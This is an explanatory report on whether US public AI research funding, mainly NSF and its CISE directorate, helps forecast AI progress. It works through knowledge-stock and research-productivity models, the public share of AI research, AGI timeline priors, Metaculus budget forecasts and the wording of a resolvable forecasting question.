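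AI systems improved quickly over much of this period. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, and 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for the model of that name, released in September 2026. The index has no natural zero, so dividing percentage growth in its scores by the growth in funding would be wrong. The pace of improvement can still be compared over time, and Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

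If NSF's AI spending had determined the pace of AI progress in the same year, progress should have been roughly steady from 2021 to 2024, but it sped up. The jump in NSF's AI total in the FY2025 plan can't explain this, because that fiscal year began in October 2024, after the acceleration. NSF's AI spending therefore fails as an indicator of current capability. Private spending on computing power and researchers is the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration.

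A longer run of data would not necessarily make the series useful for forecasting. Any two series that rise over time will be correlated, even unrelated ones such as NSF's AI budget and cinema ticket prices. A useful test would check whether unusually large increases in funding came before unusually fast progress. One capability index covering a few years doesn't include enough separate episodes for that test.

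### Does the money act later, through people?

Supporters of public funding can argue that AI progress should be compared with budgets from about a decade earlier. Grants train students who take years to finish, and some of them later build the leading systems. On this view, progress in 2024 depended on budgets from around 2014, and the effect of today's flat budgets will appear in the 2030s.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's findings support this argument. The number of new doctorates in science, engineering and mathematics rose noticeably from the seventh or eighth year after an increase in non-defence research funding. It peaked around the tenth year, at more than 1 per cent above its previous path for each 1 per cent added to the research stock. The careers of Krizhevsky and Sutskever also fit the argument. Both were graduate students in a publicly supported group when they won the 2012 contest,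 and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

In the same study, the number of people working in research rose by up to 0.5 per cent three to eight years after the increase and then fell back, probably because the extra money ran out. Training more people doesn't guarantee that more of them stay in research, or that they stay in the country that paid. A country's budget may therefore predict the world's supply of AI researchers better than the country's own supply.

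The argument cannot be disproved if its supporters can choose any delay that fits. A fair test would fix the delay in advance, perhaps at seven to ten years for the doctorate and a few more for the graduate to contribute to a major system. Funding for IIS, the NSF division that funded most of the agency's AI grants, does not clearly support the argument even under a loose version of this test. It rose steadily from 2009 to 2015, with no burst that would explain the acceleration of 2024.

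Better data would track individual researchers. Technical reports on leading AI models often list contributors, whose names could be matched with records of who paid for their doctorates. NSF's yearly survey of new US doctorates collects information on sources of support, and some universities share payroll records that show which grants paid which students. Because able students win more grants and would probably do well anyway, the study would need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a public fellowship. If fellowship winners were no more likely than these applicants to work on leading systems ten or fifteen years later, the fellowships would have rewarded talented students without adding to the supply of AI talent.

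Estimating how long public funding takes to affect AI progress requires a one-off change in funding. The United States had one in 2009, when Congress gave NSF an extra $3 billion to help the economy out of recession. Some computing departments received much more of it than others. If public funding advances AI by training researchers, the departments that received more should have produced more AI doctorates from about 2016, and their graduates should now be more common among the people credited on leading models than the departments' earlier record would suggest.

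## Using the series in a forecast

To turn a funding series into a forecast, a forecaster needs to assume how long research stays useful and how much faster a field progresses when more effort goes into it. Economists have a standard formula for each. For public AI funding, the forecast depends at least as much on the share of all AI research that governments fund.

### The knowledge stock

Research that a government funds this year stays useful until better work replaces it. The knowledge stock adds up past spending and subtracts an allowance for that loss:

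K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + R(t − L)

K(t) is the stock in year t, and R is yearly spending adjusted for inflation. δ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each year, and L is the number of years before spending produces anything.

Suppose an agency has spent $1,000 million a year for decades and δ is 15 per cent, a conventional rate for company research. The stock settles at $6,667 million, where the yearly loss equals the yearly addition. If the agency then cuts its spending by a third, the stock stays the same for L years. It then falls by 5 per cent in the first year, and is 19 per cent below its starting level after five years and 27 per cent below after ten.

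Nobody knows the right depreciation rate, δ, for AI research. A year's contribution loses half its value in a little over four years at 15 per cent, and in more than 13 years at 5 per cent. The hand-written rules of 1980s expert systems lost their value quickly, but backpropagation is still used to train models. The calculation is therefore worth running at both rates.

The stock also needs a starting value. This is usually the first year's spending divided by the sum of δ and the growth rate of spending before the series began, and that growth rate is often a guess. NITRD's AI series is short, and with δ at 15 per cent, 44 per cent of the assumed starting stock would remain after five years, so a stock built from NITRD's AI totals is largely an assumption. The CISE budget is a worse measure of AI funding but goes back far enough to avoid this problem.

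### The research production function

The second formula relates effort to the pace of progress. A general version is:

Pace = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, the pace is its yearly growth rate, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The elasticity λ is the percentage change in pace that follows a 1 per cent change in effort. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the technology advances.

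*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated β for several fields. It measured effort by dividing research spending by the average income of male graduates, which converts dollars into the number of researchers the money could hire.

They mostly set λ to 1, so doubling the effort doubles the pace. They also tried 0.75, to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, and noted that economists do not agree on a value. They expected λ to be lower over short periods, because a sudden expansion has to draw on existing researchers.

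| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed US companies, over three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

Research productivity here means the pace of progress per unit of effort. In chips it fell 18-fold, because companies needed 18 times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Yet β for chips is the lowest in the table apart from one of the two cotton estimates. Chip research got harder quickly because the industry was advancing quickly. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent, which gives a β of 0.2 (7 divided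 by 35).

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates of the return to AI software research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. This return, roughly λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the data behind them are poor. With λ at 1, the ratio is 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy, so a forecaster can't simply borrow a value from another field.

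Fieldhouse and Mertens's range of 0.11 to 0.2 relates the stock of public research to the level of productivity across the economy, not to the pace of one technology, so it is not a value for λ either.

### The public share of AI research

The best official figure for AI research inside American companies comes from *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, published by NSF's statistics centre, NCSES. It puts the total at $37.0 billion in 2022, of which the companies themselves paid for $33.4 billion. The $33.4 billion is the figure to compare with federal spending, because the other $3.6 billion may include federal contracts.

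Both figures carry a warning flag. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* explains that the flag marks estimates based more than half on imputation and reweighting for companies that did not respond. The data year also ended just after ChatGPT's release, so an estimate for 2025 has to assume some growth. The table compares the results of several growth assumptions with NITRD's FY2025 estimates of $4.19 billion for all federal AI research and $2.36 billion for core AI.

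| Company-funded AI research in 2025 | Federal share, all AI | Federal share, core AI only |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion (no growth since 2022) | 11% | 7% |
| $67 billion (doubled) | 6% | 3% |
| $100 billion (tripled) | 4% | 2% |
| $167 billion (five times as much) | 2% | 1% |

A share of 4 per cent is thus a reasonable working figure, but it requires company research to have grown by about 44 per cent a year if all federal AI money counts. If only core AI counts, growth of 19 per cent a year is enough. Federal money pays for a much larger share of American research overall, about 19 per cent in 2024 according to estimates in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

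Technology companies' capital spending is a poor measure of their annual research spending, though the figures are more recent and easier to find. Data centres also run products for customers and last for several years, so treating their whole cost as one year's research would make the public share look far too small.

A forecaster might give a public dollar more weight than a private one because academic groups usually publish what they find, so everyone can build on it, while companies keep some of their best methods secret. Counting each public dollar twice would raise a 4 per cent share to about 8 per cent. But companies pay for very large experiments that universities can't afford, and some recent progress has depended on those.

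### A cut of one third

For a small change in public funding, the production function reduces to:

Change in pace ≈ λ × public share × change in public funding

If the public share is 4 per cent and λ is 0.5, a one-third cut in public funding lowers total effort by 1.3 per cent and the pace of progress by about 0.7 per cent. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, lower than either value Bloom and colleagues used. The pace would fall by 1.3 per cent if λ were 1, and by 1.9 per cent if λ were 0.5 and the public share were 11 per cent.

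This calculation treats public money as if it bought research the same year. The alternative is that it mainly trains people, who start contributing about five years later. That case needs different assumptions:

- Public money pays to train 30 per cent of new AI researchers, so a cut of one third removes 10 per cent of each new cohort.
- New researchers make up 20 per cent of the workforce each year.
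- Nobody else pays for the lost places, and students who lose them do not enter the field.
- Effort is proportional to the number of researchers, and λ is still 0.5.

The first smaller cohort enters the workforce in year 5, making the workforce 2 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. The gap widens with each cohort and approaches 10 per cent. The last column shows what happens if Congress restores the money after two years.

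| Years since the cut began | Pace lost, direct effect | Pace lost through training, lasting cut | Pace lost through training, two-year cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 14 | 0.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

By year 9, the training route produces about five times the direct effect. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that governments pay for 30 per cent of training but only 4 per cent of research. The 30 per cent is a guess, so finding out who pays for AI doctorates would improve the forecast more than refining λ. The third assumption is probably too pessimistic. If companies or foreign universities replaced half of the lost places, the training effect would be about half as large.

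A comparison within the same year can be misleading. The two-year cut, for example, has its largest effect in year 6, four years after the budget recovers.

The table holds the difficulty of new ideas constant, which is reasonable for a few years but not for decades. Slower progress leaves more of the easier ideas unfound, so the pace gradually recovers. If effort keeps growing steadily, the lasting cost is a delay equal to the time effort needs to grow back by the amount lost:

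Delay = ln(1 / (1 − c)) / ln(1 + g)

Here c is the share of effort lost and g is the yearly growth of effort. λ and β drop out because, whatever their values, the level of technology on a steady path depends only on the level of effort. With effort growing by 11 per cent a year, losing 1.3 per cent of it delays progress by about seven weeks, and losing 10 per cent of the workforce delays it by about a year.

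### A forecast built on research inputs

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, took a similar approach in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He based the estimate only on the inputs to research and the fact that AGI did not yet exist, setting aside evidence about how close AI was to AGI.

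He first treated each calendar year since 1956 as a trial that might have succeeded. Starting from a chance of 1 in 300 for the first trial and lowering it after each failure, he got a probability of 4 per cent. He then redefined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the long-run average for US research, would also give 4 per cent. But he assumed that AI research was growing at 11 per cent a year, so each year contained more trials and the probability rose to 8 per cent.

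The growth rate was the weakest input because Davidson found no direct series for the number of AI researchers, and estimates from his sources ranged from 3 to 21 per cent a year. He preferred a count of peer-reviewed papers, which had grown by about 11 per cent a year. Assuming growth of 3 per cent instead lowers the answer to about 3 per cent, and assuming 21 per cent raises it to 11 per cent.

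A cut in public funding matters much less than that. At 11 per cent growth, the 16 years to 2036 contain about 168 trials. A lasting 1.3 per cent loss of effort would remove at most 1.3 of them and lower the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a 10 per cent smaller workforce throughout would remove about 11 trials, or half a percentage point of probability. The probabilities use no evidence after 2020, so they are now of historical interest.

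Davidson's highest central estimate, 15 per cent, came from defining trials by the computing power used for the largest AI system. This computing power was growing faster than the number of researchers, and it depends far more on company budgets than on grants.

### Which questions the series can help answer

**Capability at the frontier within two years** is the question where public funding deserves least weight. Under the assumptions above, abolishing all public AI research would slow progress by about 2 per cent. Epoch AI's capability index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and progress 0.7 per cent slower would have reduced that rise by about 0.1 of a point. No forecast is accurate enough for such a difference to matter, so forecasters' time is better spent on computing power and company research.

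**Academic output** is different because public money pays for much of it. A forecaster predicting the number of AI papers from American universities in 2028 should give real weight to a fall in NSF awards in 2026. The right input is the value of grants active in each year. The forecaster can predict the number of doctorates in a similar way with a longer delay, but records of supported students are more useful for this than dollar amounts.

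For government-led projects, the budget is close to a direct measure. A public computing centre can't buy processors without money, so enacted funds and signed contracts are good evidence of when it could open, much better than pledges.

In forecasts of ten years or more, the series deserves some weight, mostly because of training, but only as an adjustment to a forecast based on other inputs. In the worked case, even a severe, lasting cut delayed progress by a year at most, and most long-range forecasts of AI are uncertain by much more than that.

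### Forecasting the budget itself

A forecast that uses future funding first needs a budget forecast. In September 2025, 15 of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters (its "Pro Forecasters") predicted funding for NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) up to FY2028. By then the President had asked for deep cuts at both agencies, and both chambers of Congress had proposed much more funding than he requested. Metaculus's *Research Agencies Outlook* (2025) gives the forecasters' predictions and reasoning.

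| FY2026 appropriation ($ billion) | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | 3.9 | 27.5 |
| House proposal | 7.0 | 48.0 |
| Senate proposal | 9.0 | 48.7 |
| Metaculus median | 8.32 | 48.22 |
| Metaculus 50% range | 7.78–8.78 | 47.26–48.98 |
| Outcome | 8.75 | 47.2 |

The forecasters gave the President's request little weight. Congress had increased NSF's budget every time he proposed cutting it in his first term, for FY2018 to FY2021, and many forecasters regarded the new request as political posturing. They thought the Senate had the most influence and was the least inclined to change NSF's budget. But they had no precedent for a $2 billion gap between the chambers, and they saw the Speaker of the House as closer to the President than earlier Republican leaders had been. Their median forecast was about two-thirds of the way from the House figure to the Senate's.

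The forecasters were right about the main point, that Congress would reject the deep cuts (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). The final $8.75 billion for NSF (ASME, *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*) was just inside their 50 per cent range. The NIH figure (Agarwal, *Congress Wraps Up FY26 Science and Education Funding Bills*) was just below their forecast, but published NIH totals don't always cover the same accounts, so a miss that small may only be a difference in definition.

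For NSF, however, simply repeating the previous budget would have been more accurate than the forecasters' median. NSF's enacted total for FY2025, $8.83 billion, was within 1 per cent of the outcome, while the median was 4.9 per cent too low. The forecasters had good reasons to expect an unusual year, but they predicted too large a change. One year doesn't prove that the simple rule is better, though this result matches the longer record.

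Their reasoning about later years included a doubtful base rate, that NSF had not been cut two years in a row for more than 30 years. NSF's total enacted funding, including emergency money, fell in both FY2024 and FY2025. The second fall, and therefore the base rate, depends on how one counts $234 million of construction money that Congress provided and the President cancelled.

The amount NSF commits can differ from the amount Congress appropriates. The forecasters expected NSF to commit $8.33 billion in FY2026, almost exactly what they expected Congress to appropriate. Their range for commitments, $7.69 billion to $8.86 billion, was slightly wider than their range for appropriations. They worried that the administration might withhold money or let it expire. NSF had also cancelled about $1.3 billion of awards in 2025, and with fewer staff it might struggle to make new ones fast enough.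 Money delayed in one year could raise the total in the next. NSF would normally publish the actual FY2026 figure in early 2027.

At NIH, obligations may stay level while the number of projects falls. The agency has started to commit the full cost of some multi-year grants in their first year instead of one year at a time. One forecaster thought this could mean about 40 per cent fewer grants for the same yearly total. During the change, a series of obligations will overstate the research under way.

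Congress normally leaves the split between directorates to NSF, but for FY2026 it set a limit. The statement accompanying the law says that no directorate in the research account should fall more than 5 per cent below its FY2024 level, according to AERA's *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies*. CISE had $989.4 million in the FY2024 plan, so its minimum would be about $940 million, slightly more than the $920 million it would receive if NSF kept the FY2025 split. Given the Senate committee's complaint about earlier limits, it is best to treat this minimum as likely, not certain.

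### Writing a question that can be resolved

Forecasting questions about budgets often fail because two official figures are both defensible. NSF's FY2025 appropriation was $9.06 billion in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) and $8.83 billion in NSF's own table, because only the first figure includes the cancelled construction money. AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026) provisionally kept the money in its total, and AIP said it would adjust the figure if the cancellation stood. A question that asked only for "NSF's FY2025 budget" could have led to a dispute over which figure to use, a difference of 2.6 per cent.

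Changes to accounts can distort the series more. For FY2026, the administration proposed moving NSF's education money into the main research account. In FY2025 terms, that would have raised the account by 16 per cent, from $7,176.5 million to $8,348.5 million, without paying for any more research. The House accepted the change, but the final law kept the accounts separate.

The following question avoids these problems. It uses CISE's whole budget because relabelling can change NSF's AI total.

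> **How much will NSF obligate for its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) in FY2027, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation?** The answer is the FY2027 actual for CISE in NSF's FY2029 budget request to Congress. Requests, enacted amounts, estimates and "current plan" figures do not count. If that document gives no actual, the answer comes from the first later NSF budget document that does. Later revisions do not change the answer. The figure includes everything NSF lists under CISE in its research account, but excludes the construction account and computing programmes in other directorates. If NSF moves programmes into or out of CISE after 1 January 2027, the answer is NSF's figure for the structure on that date, if it publishes one. If NSF abolishes, splits or merges CISE and publishes no such figure, the answer is the total for the successor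 units NSF names, as long as programmes from outside CISE make up no more than 5 per cent of it. Otherwise the question is void. It is also void if NSF publishes no FY2027 actual for CISE by 31 December 2028.

The "current plan" exclusion is necessary because NSF's last two requests gave plans where readers would expect actuals. The reorganisation clause is there because changes like those that ended the IIS division could otherwise leave the question with no answer, or with an answer about something nobody meant to forecast. The 5 per cent limit is arbitrary, but it gives forecasters a rule they can check in advance.

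A forecast of CISE's FY2027 funding can start from Metaculus, where the median forecast for NSF's whole appropriation was $8.55 billion, with a 50 per cent range of $7.85 billion to $9.14 billion. CISE had 10.6 per cent of NSF's money in the FY2025 plan. At that share it would receive about $904 million, with a range of $830 million to $966 million. The real range should be wider, because NSF may change CISE's share, spend less than Congress provides, or carry money over from FY2026.
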